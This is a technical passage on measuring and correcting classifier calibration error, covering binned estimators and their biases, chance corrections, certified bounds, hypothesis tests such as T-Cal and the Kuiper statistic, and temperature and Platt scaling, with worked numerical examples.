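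The sum is smallest when the number of bins is proportional to the cube root of n, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). With L = 1, the minimum is at about 26 bins for 1,500 cases, where the bound is 0.23, and at about 120 bins for 150,000 cases, where it is 0.05. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the bound less than fivefold. With equal-mass bins, the bound shrinks at the same rate but has larger constants, because the bin boundaries depend on the test data.

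These bounds are pessimistic. For the calibrated classifier with 1,500 cases and 15 bins, the second term is 0.12, while the expected estimate is only 0.031. The first term is too large for a curve that crosses the diagonal only once, because binning then underestimates the error in only one bin. The slope L is also unknown in practice. The bounds are therefore more useful for deciding how fast the number of bins should grow with the test set than for choosing the number. Naeini and colleagues had already used the cube root to set the range of bin counts in their recalibrator.

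Since one bias is downward and the other upward, the expected value of the binned estimate can be above or below the L1 error. A low estimate does not show that a classifier is well calibrated, and a high one may be due to chance.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that chance changes the expected value of the squared version of the estimate by at most B/n. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores and equal-width bins, the excess is almost exactly B/(6n), because p(1 − p) averages 1/6 over the range of scores. With 15 bins (B) and 1,500 cases (n), that is 0.0017, which corresponds to an L2 error of 0.041.

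This bias has been called irreducible. It disappears in large test sets only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. With one bin for every 20 cases, the squared estimate stays near 1/120, or 0.008, however large the test set is.

In their simulations, ten bins missed much of the error when the calibration curve oscillated quickly, and n/20 bins gave estimates that stayed too high even as the sample grew. With n^(1/3) or √n bins, the estimate approached the true value, but more complicated curves required more data. They also tested four pretrained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, where n/20 bins again gave estimates that were too high. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but were unreliable for the other two.

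### Subtracting the effect of chance

The average contribution of chance to a squared gap is easy to estimate, so one can subtract it. Meteorologists proposed this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed how much data it saves. For a bin with m cases, mean score s and observed frequency y, the correction replaces the squared gap (s − y)² with

(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(m − 1).

Suppose a bin has 100 cases, a mean score of 0.50 and 55 positives. The squared gap is 0.0025, and subtracting the correction, 0.55 × 0.45/99 = 0.0025, leaves a contribution of zero. With 52 positives the contribution would be negative. Negative contributions offset those from bins where chance produced an unusually large gap.

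The biases of the B bins add up to order B/n without the correction. The errors that remain after the correction have both signs and partly cancel, so their total is of order √B/n. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows roughly with √B instead of B. The proof applies to classifiers that give only B different scores, none of them too rare. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the corrected estimates were much more accurate than the uncorrected ones with 100 bins per class, but the results were mixed with ten.

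The correction removes only the upward bias. It cannot recover gaps that cancel inside a bin.

Chatterjee and Barber propose estimating the squared error without bins. They sort the cases by score, multiply Y − f(X) for each case by the same quantity for the next case, and average the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same gap but independent labels, so the expected product is close to the squared gap and needs no correction for chance.

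No exact correction of this kind exists for the L1 error. If m labels are each positive with probability q, the expected value of anything computed from them is a polynomial in q. The gap |s − q| is not a polynomial in q because it has a corner at q = s. Therefore, no formula based on the labels has expected value |s − q| for every q.

Kumar and colleagues suggest an approximate correction instead. For each bin, they draw many simulated frequencies from a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency. They recompute the estimate with these frequencies and subtract the average increase from the original estimate. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates from small samples were closer than the uncorrected ones to the binned value for the full test set. There is no proof that the correction works in general. Comparing it with another binned value also cannot reveal errors that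 cancel inside the bins.

For a perfectly calibrated classifier, this correction removes less than half of the bias. The observed frequencies already differ from the scores by chance, and the simulation adds a second random deviation of about the same size. This doubles the variance, so the average gap grows by a factor of √2, or 41%. Subtracting that increase leaves 59% of the original estimate. In the example with 1,500 cases, the expected estimate would fall from 0.031 to about 0.018.

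The same doubling is a problem for bootstrap error bars, which come from recomputing the estimate on resampled versions of the test set. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. They derive an alternative interval from a corrected estimate of the squared error. This interval accounts for the estimate's different distribution when the classifier is calibrated.

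### Tests with a known calibration error

On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closest. Roelofs and colleagues therefore simulated data with a known error. For each of ten image networks, they fitted one curve to the distribution of the network's top scores and another to its accuracy at each score. They treated both curves as the truth, which let them calculate the true error directly. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each pair of curves and compared the average estimate with the true value. All these experiments used the L2 error, so they are only indirect evidence about the L1 error.

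Every binned estimator tested had less bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. The top scores of these networks cluster near 1, so equal-width bins put most cases in the last bin and leave few in the others, where chance has a large effect.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next. They assume that a sensible classifier has a calibration curve that never decreases, so a fall suggests that the bins have become too small.

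A rough calculation connects this rule with the cube root. If a calibrated classifier has evenly spread scores, the true frequencies of neighbouring bins differ by 1/B. Chance shifts each observed frequency by up to about ½√(B/n). Falls in observed frequency from one bin to the next become common once the two are similar, which happens when B is of the order of n^(1/3).

In the simulations based on the networks, this rule made the average size of the bias about 30% smaller than using 15 equal-mass bins with the correction for chance. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the corrected estimate was better. In one simulation of such a classifier, the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the rule gave too many.

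The choice of estimator can also change which recalibrator looks best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used different estimates to choose among three recalibrators. The monotone rule led to the same choice as their reference for seven networks, compared with three for the standard binned estimate. But the reference came from fitted curves that never fall, and the rule relies on the same assumption. If the true calibration curve has a dip, the rule may stop adding bins too early to show it.

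Small errors remain hard to detect even with this rule. When Roelofs and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, they needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

### Binning as a recalibrator fitted to the test set

The L1 error is the average change that a perfect recalibrator would make to the predicted probabilities. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that the binned estimate is the average change made by an imperfect recalibrator fitted to the test set.

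One way to recalibrate is to add a constant h to every score in a bin, with h chosen separately for each bin to minimise the sum of (f(X) + h − Y)² over its cases. The best h is the bin's observed frequency minus its mean score, so every score in the bin moves by the absolute value of this difference, which is the bin's gap. The average movement over all cases is the binned estimate of the L1 error.

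On a plot of corrected scores against original scores, this recalibrator is a line of slope 1 within each bin. Histogram binning, a more obvious choice, replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency, so its lines are flat. It would therefore change the scores even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. With evenly spread scores and 15 equal-width bins, the average absolute change would be 1/60, or about 0.017, even with unlimited data.

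In the eight-case example with equal-mass bins, the fitted recalibrator adds 0.075 to the four lower scores and subtracts 0.125 from the four upper ones. It changes 0.70 to 0.775 and 0.80 to 0.675, which reverses their order. Few people would use such a recalibrator. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that real calibration curves are unlikely to jump at the bin boundaries or to have a slope of exactly 1 within each bin.

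The two biases of the binned estimate are then overfitting and underfitting. A recalibrator with too many bins fits chance fluctuations in the test set, while one with too few cannot match the shape of the true calibration curve.

One can choose the number of bins by cross-validation. Kängsepp and colleagues fit a constant for each bin on part of the test set, measure the squared error on the rest, and repeat this with different parts held out. When two bin counts perform almost equally well, they prefer the smaller one.

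One comparison used recalibrated classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images, which is large enough to estimate the true calibration curves from a million held-out cases. The fitted curve was on average 0.0095 away from the true one with 15 equal-mass bins, 0.0086 with the monotone rule and 0.0085 with cross-validation.

However, 15 equal-mass bins with a correction for chance gave some of the most accurate estimates of the calibration error itself. A fitted curve can be too high in some places and too low in others, and these errors may cancel in the average distance from the diagonal, so the best estimate of the curve does not always give the best estimate of the L1 error. The method could also use another recalibrator, such as isotonic regression, in place of the constants, so it does not require bins.

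## What finite data can prove about the L1 error

Any curve we fit to a test set may differ from the true calibration curve between the observed scores. Unless an assumption rules this out, no estimator of the L1 error, binned or not, is reliable for every classifier.

### Two populations with the same data

Populations A and B both have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In population A the classifier is perfectly calibrated, so a case with a score of 0.7 is positive with probability 0.7. In population B the range of scores is divided into five billion cells, and all cases in a cell have the same label. Each cell's label is chosen at random, with a probability of being positive roughly equal to the scores in the cell, for example 0.7 for a cell near 0.7.

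Suppose we draw 10,000 labelled cases. The chance that any two fall into the same cell is at most 1%. If none do, the labels have the same distribution as in population A, because each case comes from its own cell and a case near 0.7 is positive with probability 0.7. But the L1 error in population B, averaged over all scores, is 1/3. Near 0.7, for example, the gap is 0.3 in 70% of the cells and 0.7 in the rest, or 0.42 on average. An estimator that is close to zero for population A will also be close to zero for population B.

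Replacing the jumps between cells with steep ramps makes the curve continuous and hardly changes the example. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that continuity is not enough to make miscalibration detectable. For any test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% on calibrated classifiers, and for any sample size, there is a continuous curve with a calibration error of at least 0.1 that the test misses at least 95% of the time. On that curve, the test does no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

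The curve in the proof of this result can change with the sample size, so Ciosek and colleagues overstate the result when they say it shows that, for some continuous curves, no estimator can find the error even with infinite data. For any fixed continuous curve, an estimate from bins that slowly narrow while gaining cases will eventually approach the true error, but nobody knows in advance how many cases this takes.

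*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) studies guarantees that hold for every population. Suppose we want an interval that contains the true frequency at a new case's score with 90% probability. In a population like B, the true frequency at each score is 0 or 1 and equals the label, so the interval must contain the label 90% of the time. It must also do so in a population that has a true frequency of 0.5 everywhere but produces the same data. There the label is a coin toss, so at least 80% of the time the interval must contain both 0 and 1 and therefore cover the whole range.

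A recalibrator that guaranteed scores within 0.02 of the true frequency would give an interval only 0.04 wide. Gupta and colleagues conclude that, even in the limit of infinite data, such a guarantee is possible only if the corrected scores take at most countably many values. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which adjust scores with a smooth formula, therefore cannot have one, while histogram binning can. The two scaling methods may still calibrate well in practice, but any claim about how well they calibrate needs either an assumption about the curve or a classifier with few distinct scores, like the spam filter, where we can count the positives at each score.

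A common assumption is a limit on the slope of the curve. Under this assumption, the error in Futami and Fujisawa's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, for a fixed slope limit and a fixed share of misclassified cases, no estimator's worst-case error shrinks faster than this, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### An upper bound for curves with limited variation

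A limit on the slope is hard to justify for a real classifier. Ciosek and colleagues start from a weaker assumption, that the curve's total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls) is at most V. A curve that never decreases has a variation of at most 1, however steep it is. A curve that switches between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the diagonal for 25 cycles has a variation of about 20. No finite sample can verify a value of V, but Ciosek and colleagues consider V = 1 reasonable because a trained classifier should give higher scores to cases more likely to be positive.

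Their method produces an upper bound on the L1 error that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They concentrate on upper bounds because users usually want to certify that the error is small; Berta and colleagues obtain lower bounds by recalibrating held-out predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases into a fitting split and a measuring split, neither of which the classifier saw in training.
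2. Fit a curve Ĉ to the labels in the fitting split.
3. On the measuring split, average the absolute gap between each score and Ĉ.
4. Add allowances for everything that could make this average too low.

The last step uses the triangle inequality, which bounds the gap between the score and the true curve by the gap between the score and Ĉ plus the gap between Ĉ and the true curve.

The fitting method is total variation denoising. Sort the n cases in the fitting split by score and choose a value vᵢ for each so as to minimise

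(1/2n) Σ (Yᵢ − vᵢ)² + λ Σ |vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ|.

The first sum keeps the fitted values close to the labels, and the second penalises each change between consecutive cases. The solution is constant over long stretches and jumps only where a closer fit to the labels outweighs the penalty, so it amounts to binning with data-dependent boundaries. Between fitted scores, Ĉ takes its value at the nearest lower fitted score.

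The penalty also pulls the fitted curve towards a constant. Suppose 20% of the cases in the lower half are positive and 60% of those in the upper half. With a single jump in the middle, the best values are 0.2 + 2λ and 0.6 − 2λ. Ciosek and colleagues set λ to √(ln(4(n − 1)/δ₁)/(8n)), where δ₁ is the allowed probability that the fit is worse than the bound. If δ₁ is 1.25%, λ is about 0.014 for 10,000 cases, and the values are 0.23 and 0.57. For 100 cases, λ is 0.11, which removes the jump and leaves a constant value of 0.4.

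The full bound is the measured gap plus three allowances. The table gives the size of each allowance for V = 1 and a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among four sources of error. These sizes are for a fitted curve that also has a variation of 1 and measured gaps with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Allowance for | 10,000 cases in each split | 10 million cases in each split |
|---|---|---|
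| Chance in the average measured gap | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| Error of Ĉ at the fitted scores | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| Difference between the fitted scores and the population | 0.048 | 0.0015 |

The allowance for the error of Ĉ at the fitted scores is much the largest. Its formula is

√((2t₁² + 2t₁√(t₁² + 4t₂V) + 4t₂V)/n),

with t₁ = √(½ ln(4/δ₁)) and t₂ = √((n/8) ln(4(n − 1)/δ₁)). For large n the term 4t₂V/n dominates. It shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the outer square root turns this into 1/n^(1/4). A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the allowance only from 0.25 to 0.046. Even with ten million cases in each split, this method cannot certify that a perfectly calibrated classifier has an L1 error below about 0.048.

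The allowance for chance comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to fall from its mean. The remaining allowance is (V + V̂)√(ln(2/δ₂)/(2n)) + √(ln(2/δ₃)/(2n)), where V̂ is the variation of the fitted curve. The printed formula for the whole bound divides the sum of the measured gaps by the size of the fitting split, but it should divide by the size of the measuring split.

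### Making the curve smooth by adding noise

Ciosek and colleagues also avoid assumptions about the original curve by changing the classifier. They replace each score s₀ with a random score s close to it, drawn from the range 0 to 1 with a density proportional to 1/cosh((s − s₀)/h). This density is bell-shaped, and h sets its width. Away from the ends of the range, the average shift is about 1.17h.

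Cases with a noisy score of 0.7 come from many original scores around 0.7, so the new calibration curve at 0.7 is a weighted average of the old one over that neighbourhood. A small change in the score changes the weights only slightly, and the new curve cannot jump. Its slope at s is

(1/h) × Cov(C(S), tanh((S − s)/h)),

where C is the old curve and S is the original score of a case that now has the score s. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, and one between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1. The covariance is at most the product of the two, so the slope is at most 1/(2h). A similar argument limits the second derivative to 3/(2h²). With normally distributed noise, the same reasoning would give a slope limit of order 1/h², which is much weaker when h is small.

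The resulting bound applies to the noisy classifier, not the original, whose L1 error can be very different. In the example with two inputs, where the negative one scores 0.499 and the positive one 0.501, the L1 error is 0.499. Noise of width 1/64 mixes the two groups and reduces the error to less than 0.01. Noise can also raise the error. If every score is 0.5 and half the cases are positive, the classifier is calibrated, but the same noise moves the scores by 0.018 on average while the true frequency stays at 0.5, so the L1 error becomes 0.018. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore has to use the noisy scores in practice.

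Because the curve is now smooth, a kernel-weighted average, also called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, can estimate it. It averages the labels of nearby cases and gives closer ones more weight. The weight is typically proportional to 1 − (d/w)², where d is the distance from the score of interest and w is the window's width. Suppose there are three cases, and we use a window of 0.05 around a score of 0.60.

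| Score | Label | 1 − (d/w)² | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 | 0.84 | 34% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 0.63 | 1 | 0.64 | 26% |

The estimate is 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60. If wᵢ is the share of case i and dᵢ its distance, the expected error of the estimate is at most

b₁ Σ wᵢdᵢ + ½b₂ Σ wᵢdᵢ² + ½√(Σ wᵢ²),

where b₁ and b₂ are the limits on the first and second derivatives. The first two terms allow for the curve having different values at the neighbouring scores, and the last allows for chance in the labels. A wider window increases the first two and reduces the last.

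The upper bound is the sum of the average gap between score and estimate on the measuring split, the average of this error limit, and two Bernstein terms that account for random variation in these averages. Every part can be computed from the data. In practice, Ciosek and colleagues rotate the splits so that each case is used once for measuring and otherwise for fitting.

The proof has a small gap. It uses the kernel estimate's error averaged over possible labels in the fitting split, but the triangle inequality requires the error for the labels actually drawn. An unlucky draw could make the estimate closer to the scores than the true curve is. A standard concentration inequality should account for this by adding a term of order 1/√n, about 0.0004 for ten million evenly spread cases, which has little effect on the results.

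### How much data the bounds need

Ciosek and colleagues tested how much noise a classifier can tolerate on three two-class tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, detecting spam, and telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. Noise with h = 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, barely changed the AUROC on any task. However, the training loss was modified to account for the noise, and each test set had only 500 examples. The result also may not hold for rare events. If a fraud detector gives most transactions scores between 0.001 and 0.01, shifts of about 0.02 would largely destroy the ranking.

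With h = 2⁻⁶, the slope limit is 32. Ciosek and colleagues choose the window width using an approximation of the average bound on the kernel estimate's error. For evenly spread scores, this approximation is about 0.11 with 10,000 fitting cases and 0.011 with ten million. The best window for ten million cases is about 0.0003 wide, because the slope limit lets the curve change so quickly.

They then compared three certified methods on four simulated curves with known L1 errors. The third method uses ordinary equal-width bins and adds an allowance based on the slope limit. The table shows how fast the distance between the bound and the true error shrank, expressed as an exponent of n.

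| Method | Assumption | Exponent in theory | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-weighted average | Bounded derivatives | −1/3 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Total variation denoising | Bounded variation | −1/4 | −0.42 to −0.16 |
| Bins with a slope limit | Bounded slope | −1/3 | −0.57 to −0.35 |

The kernel method gave the tightest bounds, although its theoretical rate is the same as for bins with a slope limit. It needed about ten million cases to certify the L1 error to within 0.01 to 0.02. It also gave the lowest bounds on four real datasets of reviews, online comments and web addresses, where the true error is unknown.

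The ordinary binned estimate was very accurate on three of the four simulated curves. On the fourth, its error was large and did not fall as the dataset grew. This can happen when opposite errors cancel inside fixed bins. For a typical classifier, the binned estimate may well be closer to the truth than a certified bound, but the test data alone do not show whether the classifier is typical.

Most test sets are far too small for these bounds to be informative. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the kernel method's allowance would be about 0.065, while recalibrated networks usually have binned estimates of 0.02 or less. Ciosek and colleagues recommend adding noise where possible and assuming bounded variation otherwise, and they consider the problem intractable without either.

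Faster rates are possible when the width of the noise is fixed. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies a related error for predictions that include a variance as well as a mean, and proves a bound of order (log n)^(3/2)/√n. This is consistent with the 1/n^(1/3) bound, which applies to all curves with a given slope limit, including many rougher than those that noise produces. But the constants in the proof are large. For ten million cases, its bound on the typical error of each fitted curve is at least 0.027, so the faster rate would help only on even larger datasets.

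### Testing for perfect calibration

It is easier to test whether a perfectly calibrated classifier could have produced the labels than to estimate how large the error is. If the classifier is calibrated, the scores are the true probabilities, so we can simulate new labels from them, recompute any statistic many times, and see how often it is at least as large as the observed value. This controls false alarms without assuming that the calibration curve is smooth; smoothness affects only how well the test detects miscalibration.

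T-Cal, a test by Lee and colleagues, uses the squared binned estimate with a correction for chance much like the one Kumar and colleagues analysed. Squaring a bin's total of Y − f(X) gives a square for each case and a product for each pair of different cases. T-Cal keeps only the products, which average to zero if the classifier is calibrated. Without the correction, the estimate can be lower on average for a miscalibrated classifier than for a calibrated one, as Lee and colleagues show with an example.

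T-Cal repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is calibrated if any result is too large. Using few bins is best for detecting broad errors, and using many is best for detecting errors that change sign quickly. The threshold for each number of bins has to be stricter than it would be for a single test, to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

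For two classes and a curve with a limited slope, T-Cal can detect errors of order 1/n^(2/5), apart from a logarithmic factor, and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can achieve a better rate. A hundred times as much data makes the smallest detectable error about 6.3 times smaller, but it makes the worst-case error in estimating the L1 error only about 4.6 times smaller. Testing full calibration is much harder, and with ten classes, a hundred times as much data only halves the smallest detectable error.

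The experiments with T-Cal show why its test result does not measure the size of the calibration error. Lee and colleagues applied Platt scaling to three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and to three trained on ImageNet.

| Data | Test images | Binned estimates after Platt scaling | Networks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8,000 | 1.34% to 1.84% | 0 of 3 |
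| ImageNet | 40,000 | 1.41% to 1.90% | 3 of 3 |

The binned estimates are similar, but the larger test set provides enough evidence to reject calibration. Even on the same data, a test can reject calibration at a lower estimate and not at a higher one. For one CIFAR-100 network, T-Cal rejected calibration for a recalibrator with an estimate of 1.69% but not for another with 1.76%.

Almost no trained classifier is perfectly calibrated, so a large enough test set will usually lead to rejection of perfect calibration, even if the error is too small to matter. Failing to reject may only mean that the test set is small. Lee and colleagues also give a version of the test that tolerates a small error, but the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. A test of whether the error is below a fixed value such as 0.02 would in effect have to estimate the error.

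### The Kuiper statistic

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, propose a test without bins. The test sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of the label minus the score, starting from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total, divided by the number of cases. The totals for the eight-case test set used earlier to illustrate binning are as follows.

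| Score | Label | Label minus score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.20 |

The running total ranges from −0.20 to 0.75, so the statistic is 0.95/8, or 0.12. For a calibrated classifier, the running total is a random walk, and in large samples the statistic averages about 1.6 times √(Σ f(X)(1 − f(X)))/n. That average would be 0.22 here, so the eight cases show no sign of miscalibration, though the approximation is rough for so few cases.

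With evenly spread scores, the statistic averages about 0.017 for a calibrated classifier with 1,500 cases and 0.0017 with 150,000. This average falls in proportion to 1/√n, and there is no number of bins to choose. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the statistic can distinguish any fixed miscalibrated curve from the diagonal. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) uses the same kind of running total for weighted data and for testing whether a subgroup differs from the full population.

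The Kuiper statistic equals the largest absolute total of the gaps over any range of scores, so in large samples it approaches the cutoff calibration error that Rossellini and colleagues proposed. Ciosek and colleagues object that cumulative statistics are hard to interpret and can't compare two poorly calibrated models. The link to the cutoff error partly answers this objection, because the statistic estimates a quantity that limits the loss of users who act above a threshold. But the cutoff error can be much smaller than the L1 error. If the gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, the L1 error is 0.2, but the largest total over any range is 0.2/50 = 0.004.

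The two errors are equal if the scores are too high everywhere or too low everywhere. If the curve crosses the diagonal k times, the crossings divide the scores into k + 1 ranges, and all the gaps within a range have the same sign. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute totals over these ranges, so it is at most k + 1 times the cutoff error. For a curve with a single crossing, as in simple overconfidence, twice the Kuiper statistic is a rough upper limit on the L1 error. With 10,000 evenly spread scores and a calibrated classifier, this limit would average about 0.013. The kernel method needs about ten million cases to reach that precision. However, the limit depends on the strong assumption that the curve crosses the diagonal at most once, which is least plausible after recalibration.

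A similar trade-off appears in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. With n samples, one can estimate the cutoff error to within about 1/√n, but its guarantee does not cover remappings that reorder the scores. Covering them requires raising the cutoff error to a power of at most 2/3, and the estimate is then accurate only to within 1/n^(1/3).

The confidence interval by Sun and colleagues gives a range for the L2 error, and it includes zero when the data are compatible with perfect calibration. With two classes, the L1 error is never larger than the L2 error, so the upper end of the interval is also an upper limit on the L1 error. But the interval requires a smooth curve, and its stated coverage is exact only in the limit of large samples, whereas the bounds by Ciosek and colleagues are meant to hold at any sample size.

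## Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and other logistic recalibrators

The simplest recalibrators assume that the calibration curve has a particular shape, described by one, two or three parameters. A small calibration set is often enough to fit these parameters, but the corrected scores will remain miscalibrated if the true curve has a different shape.

For a case with score p, let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the logit. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability. Each recalibrator in this family applies the sigmoid to a simple function of the score.

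| Recalibrator | Function inside the sigmoid | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 |
| Platt scaling on logits | az + c | 2 |
| Beta calibration | a log p − b log(1 − p) + c | 3 |
| Quadratic scaling | dz² + az + c | 3 |

Because z = log p − log(1 − p), beta calibration with a = b is the same as Platt scaling on logits.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number T, the temperature. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of log 9 = 2.20. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1.10, the odds become √9 = 3 to 1, and the corrected score is 0.75. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. A score of exactly 0.5 does not change, and no other score crosses 0.5, so the predicted class stays the same.

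Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a recalibrator for neural networks. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the binned estimate of calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the formula to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities are calibrated. Calibration in this model requires 1/T = 1.

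A single temperature is sometimes exactly the right correction. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, consider a naive Bayes classifier whose input features are all copies of one calibrated feature. The classifier treats the copies as independent evidence, so k copies raise the odds to the power k. With two copies, a true probability of 0.75 (odds of 3) becomes a score of 0.9 (odds of 9). Temperature scaling with T = 2 reverses this distortion at every score.

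### Fitting the temperature

The usual choice of T minimises the log loss on the calibration set. With α = 1/T, the loss of one case is

log(1 + e^(αz)) − αzY.

For one example with logit z and label Y, the log loss has slope z(σ(αz) − Y) with respect to α = 1/T. Its second derivative, z²σ(αz)(1 − σ(αz)), is never negative, so the total loss is convex in α and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. The loss is not convex in T. As T grows, all scores approach 0.5 and the loss levels off at log 2 per example, whereas a convex function that has started to rise cannot level off.

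The slope increases with α, so bisection is enough to find the minimum. Berta and colleagues compute the slope at the midpoint of an interval, keep the half in which the slope changes sign, and repeat. Twenty steps reduce the interval's width from 10 to about 0.00001.

For the spam filter with 100 labelled emails, the best α is 0.546, so T = 1.83. The score of 0.9 becomes 0.77 and the score of 0.2 becomes 0.32, close to the observed frequencies of 0.75 and 0.30. The average gap on these emails falls from 0.12 to 0.02. No single temperature eliminates the gap, because matching the observed frequencies requires T = 2 for the score of 0.9 and T = 1.64 for the score of 0.2.

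Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average log loss of the corrected scores equals the average we would expect if those scores were the true probabilities. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature that makes the average top score equal the accuracy instead. The spam filter is right on 72% of the emails when it predicts the more probable class, and its average top score is 0.72 at T = 1.79, which is almost the same as the best temperature under log loss.

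### Temperature scaling with many classes

A neural network for k classes usually computes k numbers, also called logits, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total. Temperature scaling divides all k logits by the same T before the softmax. In terms of the original probabilities, the corrected probability of class j is

pⱼ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₖ^(1/T)).

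Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns the probability vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) into (0.19, 0.33, 0.47). Every entry approaches 1/k as T grows, and the largest approaches 1 as T approaches 0. The fit is convex in 1/T. If only the probabilities are available, their logarithms can be used as logits with the same result, because the logarithms differ from the network's logits by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

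Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each case, so accuracy doesn't change. But it can change the ranking of cases by confidence when there are more than two classes. With T = 2, the top score of (0.60, 0.40, 0) falls to 0.55 and that of (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) falls to 0.47, so the first prediction is now the more confident of the two. This matters to someone who sends the least confident predictions to a human.

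Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only recalibrator linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. Vector and matrix scaling, which have more parameters, can change it. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. This suggests that a single temperature achieved most of the improvement that per-class factors could give for their networks.

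### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, whose outputs are unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. The method fits a logistic regression to these outputs. It can also be applied to the logit z of a probabilistic classifier, which gives the recalibrated probability σ(az + c), where a is the fitted slope and c is the fitted intercept.

The intercept multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, e^c. For the spam filter, a = 0.543 and c = −0.094 give 0.75 and 0.30. Two parameters can match the frequencies at any two scores, as long as neither frequency is 0 or 1.

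A simple model shows when the intercept is necessary. Suppose the logits of positive cases follow a normal distribution with mean 2, those of negative cases follow one with mean −2, and both have variance v. By Bayes' rule, the true log odds at logit z are

4z/v + log(share of positives / share of negatives).

If the classes are equally common and v = 4, the scores are calibrated. If v = 8, the logits are too spread out and T = 2 corrects them. If there are also three negatives for every positive, the correct curve has an intercept of −log 3 ≈ −1.10, which temperature scaling cannot add. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* argues that there is no reason to expect the intercept to be zero in practice.

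An intercept can also change the predicted class. For example, the fitted curve for the spam filter turns a score of 0.52 into 0.49. If the curve is right, the new prediction is better, but an intercept fitted to a few unrepresentative cases can lower accuracy.

### Platt scaling on probabilities

Some software applies Platt's formula directly to the probability p, as σ(ap + c). Berta and colleagues include this version in *CalArena*, following scikit-learn's implementation, and compare it with the version applied to logits.

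Platt scaling applied to probabilities cannot leave calibrated scores unchanged, because ap + c would have to equal log(p/(1 − p)) at every p, and log(p/(1 − p)) is not linear in p. Applied to logits, it leaves every score unchanged when a = 1 and c = 0.

Fitting σ(ap + c) to the scores p of a perfectly calibrated classifier can damage its calibration. If the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the data are unlimited, the best values are about a = 5.2 and c = −2.6.

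| Original score | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The L1 error rises from zero to about 0.027. All corrected scores lie between 0.069 and 0.931, so this classifier could not identify events with a 1% risk.

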